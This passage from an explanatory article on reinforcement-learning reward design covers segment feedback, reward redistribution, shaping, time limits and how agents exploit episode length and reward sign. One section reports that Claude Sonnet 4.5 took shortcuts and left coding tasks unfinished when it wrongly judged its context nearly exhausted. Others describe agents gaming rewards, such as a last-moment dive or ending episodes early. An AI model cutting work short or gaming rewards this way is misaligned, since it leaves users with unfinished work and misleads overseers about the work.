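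If the robot instead repeats the action at every step, the effect on the total is 0.5L while the noise is still √L, so the number of windows needed falls to 32/L. Separate rewards for each step would not reduce this number, because the average of the L rewards in a window has the same precision as their total divided by L.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) split an episode of H steps into m equal windows and ask how m affects *regret*, the total return a learner loses during learning compared with the best policy. If the learner sees each window's total reward, the best achievable regret in the hardest tasks hardly depends on m, even with independent noise at every step. This result concerns the worst case over a class of tasks, so a single rare action can still be much harder to judge from a window's total.

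A learner can often work out individual rewards from totals because it knows what it did in each window. If two lefts and one right earned 4, and one left and two rights earned 5, then a left is worth 1 and a right 2. If the totals are noisy, the learner needs many windows and estimates the rewards by regression. But if lefts and rights always come in equal numbers, no amount of data can separate their rewards. When the learner knows how its actions change the state, one of Du and colleagues' algorithms uses experimental design to collect data that separates the rewards as well as possible.

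Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are much worse for long windows. In the same study, the chance of a thumbs-up is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the window's total. A total of 1 gets a thumbs-up 73 per cent of the time and a total of 2 gets one 88 per cent of the time, so the ratings soon show which is better. Totals of 10 and 11 both get a thumbs-up more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so the ratings are almost useless for telling them apart.

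The upper bound on regret therefore contains a factor of exp(H·r_max/2m), where H is the number of steps in the episode, m is the number of windows and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. For a 24-step episode with rewards between −1 and 1, the factor is about 160,000 with one window, 400 with two, 20 with four and 1.6 with a rating at every step. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor nearly this large in the worst case. The problem is milder if window totals stay close to zero, because a small change in the total then has a large effect on the rating.

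*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same contrast between totals and thumbs-up ratings in tasks with too many states to list, where the learner estimates rewards from known features of each state and action. The paper also lets the learner choose where to cut an episode, and concludes that equal windows do best. With rewards of up to 1 per step, one term in its bound is about 113 for two windows of four steps and 415 for windows of six and two steps, because the longer window is much harder to learn from. The model leaves out differences in how reliably people judge different cuts. A rater might judge a complete parking manoeuvre more reliably than two equal halves of it.

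### Sharing a payment out among the steps

Another approach is to divide each reward among the steps that led to it and train the agent on these shares. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential method of this kind for episodes whose reward comes at the end. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. After each step of a finished episode, the network predicts the final return from what has happened so far. The agent's new reward for that step is the change in the prediction.

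Suppose the network predicts 2 after the first step of an episode, 6 after the agent picks up a key at the second step, and 5 after it wastes fuel at the fourth, with no other changes. The final return is 7. The new rewards are 2, 4, 0, −1, 0 and 0, and the method adds the remaining 2 at the end to keep the total at 7. The agent gets credit for the key as soon as it picks it up. If the predictions were perfect, the agent could learn the value of an action by averaging the reward it gets immediately afterwards, since no action would change the rewards it expects later.

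Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the method on a task in which only the first action matters. It picks one of two branches, one of which carries a bonus. The agent then moves at random between states that add to or subtract from the final reward, but these effects average to zero. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to learn the right first action, over 100 runs. *Monte Carlo* learning uses the full return of each finished episode, while *Q-learning* uses bootstrapping.

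| Steps of delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changes with the delay. On average, its advantage over Monte Carlo seems to grow more nearly in proportion to the delay, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest that it grows exponentially. Compared with a delay of 10, Monte Carlo takes 4.6 times as many episodes at a delay of 35 and 6.7 times as many, or 73,243, at a delay of 50. The aisle calculation predicts roughly proportional growth, since each random move adds independent noise to the delayed reward. The results vary widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 60,000 episodes for Monte Carlo at a delay of 35.

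The gains were smaller on 52 Atari games, where the researchers added RUDDER to PPO. RUDDER finished training with the higher score in 29 games, and PPO alone did in 23. The improvement was clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the score depends on how the player steers the ball many frames earlier. The researchers warn that the LSTM takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can assign rewards to steps that had no effect.

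Later work extended the idea to episodes with several rewards, one per window. In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025) call each window a *bag* and train a network, the Reward Bag Transformer, to estimate the reward for each step inside it. The network uses what happened before and after a step, since a robot's push-off may only prove useful once the robot lands. Training pushes the estimates for a bag to add up to the bag's total reward. The network also learns to predict the next state, which helps it model how the environment works.

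The researchers tested this on simulated robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and 1 million steps of training. In one test, the bags were 25 to 200 steps long, with gaps or overlaps of up to 10 steps. The table shows the average score over six runs for the new method and three alternatives. SAC learned directly from the summed rewards, IRCR split each sum evenly, and RRD trained a simpler reward model.

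| Robot | SAC | IRCR | RRD | Reward Bag Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 369 | 2,272 | 5,123 |
| Hopper | 318 | 3,353 | 2,184 | 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 788 | 10,854 | 9,710 | 11,282 |
| Walker2d | 193 | 4,145 | 3,537 | 4,983 |

Splitting each window's reward evenly across its steps recovers 96 per cent of the best score on HalfCheetah but only 7 per cent on Ant. An even split can work because an action that tends to appear in high-reward windows gets more credit on average, even though it shares that credit with the other steps in the window. With regular windows of 5 to 500 steps, learning directly from the summed rewards got worse as the windows got longer, while the new method did best at every length. However, the new method takes longer to train than methods without a reward model, and it requires known window boundaries.

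### Payments that are not plain sums

A person who rates a clip may not simply add up its moments. *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research that finds people give extra weight to remarkable moments. The paper studies *composite* rewards, where the reward for a window is some function other than the sum of the rewards inside it. SumSquare squares each reward, keeping its sign, and then adds the results, while SquareSum adds the rewards first and then squares the total. Max takes a weighted sum that gives most of the weight to the highest rewards and multiplies it by the number of steps. The table shows each rule's result for three windows with the same total reward.

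| Rewards in the window | Sum | SumSquare | SquareSum | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Under SumSquare and Max, an agent gains by concentrating its reward in one step. Under SquareSum, timing within a window doesn't matter, but the agent gains by concentrating its reward in one window. Eight units of reward split 4 and 4 between two windows give a total of 32, a 5 and 3 split gives 34, and all eight in one window give 64. SquareSum therefore works much like a bonus for hitting a target, except that the reward doesn't jump at any particular total.

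To learn from such payments, the researchers trained a network to estimate a reward and a weight for each step so that the weighted sum matches the payment. They tested it with SAC on five simulated control tasks, with windows of 5 to 500 steps and three runs per setting. Methods that assume a plain sum did much worse on these payments than on plain sums. The new method beat them in most settings, though its scores fell somewhat with longer windows under SquareSum.

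When each window's reward really was a sum, the new method did about as well as the best alternatives, so dropping that assumption hurt performance little. In an example with the Ant robot and 25-step windows, the method's weights stayed close to 1 for plain sums. Under Max, they peaked at the steps with the highest true rewards. This is encouraging evidence that the network can learn how rewards are combined, but the rewards were simulated, and human ratings may follow no fixed formula.

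### When sharing out rewards changes the best policy

Dividing a summed reward among its steps leaves the best policy unchanged if each policy's expected return stays the same. Without discounting, this holds whenever the shares add up to the summed reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this for rewards given at the end of an episode, and Tang and colleagues prove it for rewards given once per bag. An even split and a perfect one therefore have the same best policies, though they can differ greatly in how fast the agent learns. Neither proof guarantees that the agent will find the best policy.

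The result also applies to quotas. Sharing out a payment that includes a bonus doesn't change how much the agent can gain by moving work across the boundary. To remove that incentive, the designer would have to change the payment itself.

With discounting, moving a reward to a different step changes its value. Suppose the action that leads to Late's reward of 7 happens at the first step. At γ = 0.9, moving the reward from the sixth step to the first raises Late's return from 4.13 to 7, so Late overtakes Early. A myopic agent would also start responding to a consequence it used to ignore. RUDDER's algorithms assume no discounting. To keep the ranking under discounting, the redistributed rewards have to preserve the discounted total, for example by giving a reward of 4.13 at the first step.

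Errors in a learned reward model can also change the ranking. RUDDER corrects its prediction error at the end of the episode, so the total is exact. The Reward Bag Transformer learns to match each window's reward but may miss slightly, in which case the proof no longer strictly applies. The network for composite rewards is further from the proof's conditions because it labels each step using a stretch of recent history that need not match the window used to compute any reward.

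*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, adds new rewards without moving the existing ones. The designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and at every step adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the agent's reward, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a robot's potential is 10 at the goal's doorstep and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, stepping onto the doorstep adds 9 and stepping off again subtracts 10. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and the round trip gains nothing.

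Over a whole episode of n steps, the potentials in between cancel in the same way, and the extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The agent can't change where it starts, so if the last state always has a potential of 0, the extra rewards add the same amount to every policy's return, and the best policy stays the same.

Small departures from the formula can break this. If the designer forgets the γ and adds a reward of Φ(next) − Φ(current), stepping onto the doorstep adds 10 and stepping off subtracts only 9 after discounting, so the robot gains 1 per round trip. If the designer rewards progress but sets no penalty for losing it, the robot gains even more by going back and forth. And if different endings have different potentials, the shaping favours some endings over others.

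Even when shaping is safe, it may not solve the problem of delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a 20-step task in which the best opening brings a reward of −50 at the second step and 150 at the end, while any other opening brings 50 at the second step and nothing more. RUDDER learned the best opening much faster than three forms of potential-based shaping did. The researchers argue that shaping was slower because it leaves the original reward at the end of the episode, so the learner still has to trace that reward back to the opening.

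### Longer steps in sepsis treatment

The length of a window seems to matter when a program learns to treat sepsis from medical records, though it is hard to say why. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with fluids and with drugs called vasopressors. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained a type of deep Q-network on the records of 7,956 intensive-care patients to recommend one of 25 combinations of doses at each step. Its reward was the fall in the patient's predicted risk of death since the previous step, measured in log-odds.

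The researchers compared one-hour steps with the four-hour steps used in earlier work. With four-hour steps, the program recommended vasopressors 40 per cent more often and fluids alone 34 per cent less often. But the longer steps also changed how recent the patient data were and how often the program could adjust a dose. If the discount per step stayed the same, the longer steps also changed the discount per hour.

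The reward is an unlikely cause. Each reward is a change in predicted risk, so over a whole stay the rewards add up to the difference between the first prediction and the last. Without discounting, that total would be the same for one-hour and four-hour steps if the predictions were the same. The effect also depended on the network that summarised each patient's history. With a different network, four-hour steps led the program to recommend more fluids, including more than twice as many maximum doses.

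Lu and colleagues also replaced the per-step reward with one based on the patient's condition at the end of the stay and later survival. The recommendations then varied more between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, as one might expect when credit assignment is harder. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two rewards also measure different things and the researchers stopped training earlier with the long-term reward.

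Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, ran a more controlled comparison. They used the same 18,377 intensive-care stays for steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and scaled the fluid doses to the length of the step. The reward was 100 for survival, given once at the end, and 0 otherwise, so the step length did not change how rewards were added up. But they used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step for every step length. At the first step of an 80-hour record, survival was therefore worth about 45 with one-hour steps and 91 with eight-hour steps.

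They tested each policy on records cut into each of the four step lengths, and used the outcomes of patients whose doctors had made similar choices to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy. In one of two training set-ups, the policies with one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the pattern differed in the other. The differences were often small. On records cut into four-hour steps, the four policies from the better set-up scored between 94.4 and 94.9 out of 100, against 94.1 for the doctors, and their margins of error overlapped.

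## Fixed time limits and what agents do near the end

Designers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Some tasks have a real deadline, like a game played against the clock. In others, the agent could continue indefinitely, but the designer ends the episode so that the agent can restart from a different state and gather more varied experience. A *time-out* is an end imposed by a clock, while a *termination* is an end that comes from the task itself, such as a robot falling over or reaching its goal.

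When a task has a real deadline, an agent gains by ignoring penalties that would come after it. For example, a company in a business simulation that stops on a fixed date gains by ignoring bills due after that date. If the time limit exists only for training, the same behaviour is a fault, because the trained agent will keep running past the limit and incur those penalties.

### The Last Moment problem

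Under a real deadline, the best action can depend on how much time is left, even if nothing else changes. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a task called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every later step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps.

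If n steps are left, including the current one, jumping now gives an undiscounted return of 2 − n, which is −4 with six steps left, 0 with two and 1 with one. The best plan is therefore to stay for T − 1 steps and jump on the last step.

Without a time limit, the penalties never stop. The discounted return from jumping is 1 − (γ + γ² + …), which equals (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ), so the agent should jump only if γ is below ½. At γ = 0.99 the return is −98, and the agent should stay in A forever. At γ = 0.4 the return is ⅓, and the agent should jump at once, because waiting would shrink it.

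The same threshold applies to a discounted agent with a deadline. The agent does best to jump at the last step if γ is above ½ and at the first step if γ is below ½, while at exactly ½ every jumping time gives the same return. For any γ above ½, the best policies with and without a deadline are identical until the final step, so a tester who watched only the earlier steps could not tell them apart. A tester who let the episode continue after the jump would see the agent lose 1 at every step.

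### Acting without a clock

An agent that can't see how much time is left can't follow the best plan, because state A looks the same at every step. Pardo and colleagues conclude that such an agent can do no better than stay put. With undiscounted rewards, this is true when the limit is three steps or more. When the limit is two, an agent that tosses a coin at each step gets 0.25 on average, because it has a one in four chance of staying and then jumping, which gives 1, and every other outcome gives 0.

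A time limit that the agent can't observe can also interfere with learning a policy that doesn't depend on the time left. In the same paper's Two-Goal Gridworld, one corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20. Each move has a penalty of 1, and staying still has none. The episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. The agent starts in a random cell, so it should head for a goal if one is within three moves and otherwise stay where it is. It needs to know only its position to follow this rule.

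Q-learning doesn't find this rule if the agent can't observe how much time is left. Next to the larger goal, one move gives 50 − 1 = 49, so the estimate settles at 49. In cells further away, the agent has one, two or three steps left. On a third of visits, time runs out on the next move and the update counts only the −1. On the other two thirds, it also adds the discounted estimate for the next cell. With γ = 0.99, the estimate therefore settles at −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (the best neighbouring estimate), which is about 31 at two moves from the larger goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. An agent four moves away can't arrive in time, so the best it can get is 0, but the estimate of 12 leads it to set off anyway and lose about 3 in move penalties.

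The researchers also gave the agent a separate table of estimates for each number of steps left, and it learned the best policy easily. Monte Carlo learning would avoid the false estimates too, because it never adds an estimate for a cell the agent had no time to use. But it would not solve the Last Moment problem, where the best action depends on how much time is left.

Their third task, the Queue of Cars, shows how a deadline changes the amount of risk worth taking. The agent's car is in a queue, nine slots from its exit. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. If it stays in the queue, it has a 50 per cent chance of moving up one slot. If it tries to overtake, it has an 80 per cent chance of moving up and a 10 per cent chance of crashing, which ends the episode.

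With unlimited time, the car is sure to reach the exit eventually if it stays in the queue, but has only a 35 per cent chance if it overtakes at every step. Under a deadline, the better choice depends on how many steps are left. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of success instead of 50. With two steps left, it should wait once and overtake only if the queue doesn't move. That succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for overtaking straight away.

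PPO agents that could see the remaining time learned to adjust their risks in this way. Agents that could not see it could only learn a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each slot. Different training runs settled on different mixes, none of which was optimal.

### Two remedies

Pardo and colleagues propose one remedy for each kind of limit. If the deadline is real, the designer adds the remaining time to the agent's input, which they call *time-awareness*. If the limit exists only for training, the learner keeps bootstrapping at a time-out as if the episode had continued, which they call *partial-episode bootstrapping*. The table shows the target that each method moves its value estimate towards after one step, where r is the reward, s′ the next state, V the estimated value and n the number of steps left, counted before the action.

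| | Time-awareness | Partial-episode bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Most reward before a real deadline | Most reward in a task that carries on |
| Ordinary step | r + γV(s′, n − 1) | r + γV(s′) |
| Termination | r | r |
| Time-out | r | r + γV(s′) |

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright and could stay upright forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, being upright has a value of 100. When an episode times out, partial-episode bootstrapping still includes the discounted value of the next state, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A learner that treats the time-out as a termination uses a target of 1, as if the robot had fallen.

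If that learner also lacks a clock, it gets both targets for the same upright state and learns a value in between. If all upright states look alike and a time-out occurs every T steps, the estimate settles at 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)). This is 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps, 75 for 300 and 34 for 50. The error has the same effect as a lower discount factor, so a short limit makes the agent less patient than its designer intended.

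The remedies suit different problems. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that bootstraps at the time-out never jumps at any γ above ½, so it misses an available reward of 1. In the gridworld, the same method makes the agent head for the 50 from any distance. That would be wrong with a real limit of three steps, but it is the best policy without one, because even from seven moves away the larger goal is worth about 40 after discounting and move penalties, more than the 19 for stepping onto the adjacent smaller goal.

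### The 2018 robot experiments

Pardo and colleagues then tested both remedies on simulated robots, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. They first trained PPO with and without the remaining time as an extra input. At γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed similarly at first, but on tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid the version without the time input then stopped improving. As a robot gets better at staying upright, more of its episodes reach the time limit, so it trains on more conflicting targets. Without discounting, the conflicts are larger, and PPO without the time input often failed drastically.

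The clearest end-of-period behaviour came from Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that could see the clock learned to hop efficiently and then dive forward just before time ran out, which the researchers call a "photo finish". The dive gains some extra distance, and the robot would fall only after the last reward. With no discounting, the agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

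The dive is useless to an agent that has to keep hopping, so the researchers trained PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping and let the test episodes run for up to a million steps. They report that an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps, about a second and a half of simulated time, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In their plotted comparison, which used training episodes of 300 steps, the method significantly outperformed standard PPO on both Hopper and Walker2d. It also did far better in a task with no terminations, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes in that task lasted 50 steps, enough to reach about one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000.

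They also found that mishandled time-outs can harm learners that store and reuse old experience. How often an agent runs out of time depends on how it behaves, so old records reflect the time-outs of an earlier, worse policy. In a small maze with a 200-step limit, Q-learning got worse quickly as its store grew. Once it bootstrapped at time-outs, it learned much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

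### A language model near its limit

Language models also work under a limit, the *context window*, which is the amount of text they can take into account at once. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 approached this limit, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was nearly out of room, even if plenty remained. Fortune (2025) reports that the model consistently underestimated how much room it had left. The shortcuts stopped when Cognition switched on a window of a million tokens (pieces of words) but used at most 200,000.

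This suggests that the apparent limit caused the shortcuts, since the usable room was much the same. The model behaved like an agent whose clock is fast. In the Last Moment problem, an agent whose clock is three steps ahead jumps three steps early and gets a return of −2 instead of 1. But Cognition's observations come from using a finished product and don't show whether the model learned the behaviour from rewards or in some other way.

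### Terminated and truncated

OpenAI's Gym, for years the most widely used software for reinforcement learning experiments, made this mistake easy. This standard interface between agents and environments returned a single "done" signal when an episode ended and put the reason in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled time-outs correctly.

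Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two signals, and its successor, Gymnasium, kept them. "Terminated" means the task itself has ended, and "truncated" means something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut the episode short. The developers considered options that would have let old programs keep running, but rejected them partly because those options wouldn't have prompted programmers to fix their code. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the faulty target as r + γ(1 − done)V(s′). The correct target differs only in using "terminated" instead of "done".

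The designer still has to decide whether reaching a deadline counts as a termination or a truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a race over a set number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash just afterwards. If it counts as a truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer. When the time limit is part of the task, the Farama Foundation treats it as a termination and recommends adding the remaining time to the state.

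Bootstrapping at time-outs, but not at terminations, is now routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for learners that reuse stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library, builds in the same rule. It also covers batches of training experience that run out in the middle of an episode, which are easy to confuse with time-outs and terminations. The episode hasn't ended in this case, so the learner has to include the estimated value of what follows.

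The correction needs some care in practice because robot simulators usually reset as soon as an episode ends, so the next state they return belongs to a new episode. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) changed their simulator to also return the last state before the reset. They store that state instead of its estimated value because SAC may reuse a record many times, and an old estimate would become out of date. PPO discards its data after each round, so it can compute the value once. With this change and three others, SAC matched or beat PPO's rewards on seven different legged robots, but the paper does not report how much the time-out handling contributed.

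*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes running episodes past their nominal limit instead, until the missing rewards hardly count. If rewards are at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, another 459 steps bring the largest possible error below 1. This avoids relying on an estimate at the nominal limit, but it requires extra simulation.

Time-outs can also mislead evaluators. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) points out that evaluators underestimate a policy if they assume that every robot that ran out of time would never have reached its goal. The paper uses bootstrapping to give credit for progress made before the cut-off.

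Evidence on how much the correction helps is mixed. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare more than 50 design choices (*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, 2020). They found that special handling of time-outs made no apparent difference, and suggest this is probably because the limit was long, at 1,000 steps. This fits the upright-robot calculation, in which a 1,000-step limit lowers the estimate by only 9 per cent.

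But *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from the correction with the same limit, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes reach the limit more often. So the length of the limit can't be the whole explanation. The learning algorithm may also matter, since Andrychowicz and colleagues studied only methods that learn from fresh data, like PPO.

### What resets do for learning

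A designer might prefer to avoid the trouble time limits cause by training without them. Wan and colleagues tried this on their five tasks without resets and compared the results with versions in which the agent was reset at random, with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. The table shows how much the best of the three reset rates improved the final average reward, measured from the level of an agent that acts at random. Choosing the best rate somewhat overstates the benefit of resets.

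| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| HumanoidStandup | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| SpecialAnt | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
| Pusher | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reacher | n/a | 1% | 5% | 3% |

(DDPG without resets did worse than random on Reacher, so the percentage has no meaning there.)

The researchers found two reasons for the large gains. In HumanoidStandup, where a robot lying on the ground has to get up, an agent without resets stayed in one poor position for long periods. It could have escaped, but it didn't explore enough to find out how. Resets moved the agent out of that position.

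In Swimmer, the problem was the opposite. The angle of the robot's front segment drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, so the network kept receiving new input values even though the robot's physical position was not new. Converting the angle to its equivalent within a single turn raised average reward by 1,608 per cent for DDPG, 347 per cent for TD3 and 1,027 per cent for SAC, without any resets. A designer may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of resets by describing the state better.

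Training often runs thousands of copies of an environment in parallel, and if they all start together, they all time out together. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a case with 375-step episodes and an update every five steps, where the learner sees the start of an episode only once every 75 updates. Starting the copies at different points in the episode gives every update a mixture of early and late states, which helps most when episodes are long.

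Wan and colleagues also tested what changes when rewards after a reset count. They used their five tasks in which events such as falls trigger a reset, with a penalty of 10 for each reset. In one version the agent maximised reward only up to the reset, and in the other it maximised reward across resets. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 8 per step loses future rewards worth about 800 by falling if only rewards before the reset count. If later rewards count too, it loses little more than the penalty and the reward it misses while getting back up to speed.

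The agents behaved accordingly in most cases. On Humanoid, SAC trained across resets earned 8.01 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while SAC trained up to the reset earned 6.16 and fell 1.4 times on average. The penalties for 164 falls come to only 0.16 per step, far too little to offset the higher reward from the riskier gait. Exceptions included PPO on Walker2d, where training across resets led to more falls and less reward.

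A higher penalty often reduced falls with little loss of reward. Raising it from 1 to 100 cut SAC's falls on Humanoid from 215 to 2.2, while its reward before penalties barely changed, from 7.64 to 7.61 per step. On Ant, however, the higher penalty cut DDPG's reward from 7.13 to 4.60, and its resets rose from 21 to 29. The size of the penalty therefore affects how well the agent learns as well as how much reward it loses by falling, and the designer may have to find a good value by trial and error.

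In the last experiment, the agent decided when to reset, using an added action that set the probability of a reset at each step. In principle this should help, since the agent can avoid needless resets. In many cases the results were similar to those with automatic resets, and PPO did better on HalfCheetah and Ant. But all four algorithms did much worse on Humanoid, where the agent has to learn to recognise falls it can't recover from. DDPG ended up below the level that random actions achieve there with automatic resets.

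## Totals and averages when the agent controls how long it runs

Many agents can end their own episodes, as when a robot reaches its goal or falls over, or a language model stops writing and submits its answer. If the return is the sum of the rewards, such an agent may gain by ending the episode early or by prolonging it. If the return is the mean, it may gain by stopping while its rewards so far are high. The two rules can rank plans differently only when the number of steps can vary between episodes.

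### The sign of the reward per step

Terminating an episode is equivalent to getting a reward of 0 at every later step. If rewards are summed without discounting, an agent that gets a positive reward at each step therefore gets a higher total by keeping the episode going, and one that gets a negative reward at each step gets a higher total by ending it.

Suppose the designer subtracts a constant c from every reward in the six-step task. If all episodes last six steps, every plan loses 6c, so Late is still the best. If the agent can stop after any step, taking Early's 5 and stopping gives a return of 5 − c, while Late gives 7 − 6c, so stopping is better whenever c is above 0.4. Reward centering, which doesn't change the ranking of policies in a continuing task, can therefore change the best plan once the agent can stop.

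Discounting limits this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and a small reward c for every step before that. If it is about to reach the goal but waits one step, it gets c + 10γ instead of 10, so waiting is better if c is above 10(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that threshold is only 0.1. If c is 0.2, the robot's best choice is never to finish, because waiting forever gives a discounted return of 20, compared with 10 for finishing immediately.

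A negative reward per step can give an agent a higher return for failing early than for finishing its task. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step and needs 200 steps to reach a goal worth 100. Its undiscounted return for reaching the goal is −100, while driving off a ledge at the first step gives −1. To make reaching the goal the better option, the designer would need to add a penalty of more than 99 for falling or increase the reward at the goal.

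### Imitation rewards with only one sign

This problem is harder to spot when the rewards come from a neural network. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found it in *adversarial imitation learning*, which trains an agent to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, and is commonly either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. Both favour acting like the expert, but the first also favours long episodes and the second short ones.

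The paper's example has a start, a halfway point and a goal. The expert goes straight through, while the agent returns once from the halfway point to the start before reaching the goal. The move to the halfway point makes up half of the moves on each route, so D is ½ and the first formula gives a reward of 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so D is ⅔ and the reward is 1.10. The move back never appears in the demonstrations and earns 0. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 1.78 and the route with the loop has 2.44. Copying the expert exactly gives a higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

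With log D, the agent gains by ending the episode quickly, which is a problem in tasks where the expert survives for a long time. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training because the discriminator can easily distinguish the untrained agent from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end episodes early at that stage instead of imitating the expert.

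They fix this by also learning a reward for what comes after the episode ends. They treat the end as a state that lasts for ever, and the discriminator learns whether the expert's demonstrations lead there. If that state earns 0.5 per step, reaching it is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, compared with about 35 for going round the loop for ever. If the expert avoids ending the episode, the learned reward for that state can be low, and the agent gains by surviving.

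The sign of the reward can also make an imitation method look better than it is. When the task is to stay upright, an agent can often succeed with any reward that is always positive, so its success is weak evidence that it learned anything from the expert.

### Stopping while the mean is high

When the return is the mean reward, adding a constant to every reward changes the return of every plan by the same amount, whatever its length, so the sign of the reward per step no longer matters. But the agent's choice of when to stop still affects its return, because later rewards can raise or lower the mean. If the first k rewards have a mean of m and the next j have a mean of x, the overall mean is (km + jx)/(k + j), which is above m only if x is above m. The agent should therefore stop unless it expects the rewards between now and some later stopping point to average more than those so far.

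In the six-step task, an agent that can stop after step 1 prefers Early, which then has a mean of 5. Late has a mean of 1.17 because it still has to run all six steps to reach its reward. When every episode lasted six steps, Late had the highest mean and Early the lowest.

A bad start has the opposite effect. If the first reward is −10 and every later reward is 0, stopping at once gives a mean of −10, while idling until step 100 gives −0.1. Idling improves the agent's return by 9.9 without undoing whatever caused the −10.

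An agent can also raise its expected mean reward without any skill, by stopping after a lucky result. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin, and the agent may toss once or twice. If it stops after a first toss of 1 and otherwise tosses again, its mean is 1 half the time and averages 0.25 the other half, for an expected mean of 0.625. A designer can prevent this by dividing the total reward from all episodes by the total number of steps. The agent averages 0.75 in reward and 1.5 tosses per episode, so its pooled mean is 0.5, the same as for an agent that always tosses twice.

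Pooling still favours taking Early's 5 and stopping. This is right if the next episode starts at once, because the agent then earns 5 per step in the long run. If the agent instead sits idle until the original six steps are over, the designer should count the idle steps too.

### Reward per decision and reward per second

Dividing total reward by the number of steps can mislead when steps take different amounts of time. Suppose a patrolling robot can keep repeating either of two trips. The short one takes 10 seconds and finds 2 spills, and the long one takes 60 seconds and finds 3. The long trip gives more reward per decision, but the short trip gives four times as much per second (0.2 against 0.05).

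Shah, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep R-Learning for Continual Area Sweeping*, studied a robot that moves around a building looking for events such as spills or misplaced objects. Each decision is a choice of where to go next, so an ordinary average-reward learner would maximise events found per decision. To make it maximise events per second instead, they set the reward after decision n to

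n · φₙ/tₙ − (n − 1) · φₙ₋₁/tₙ₋₁

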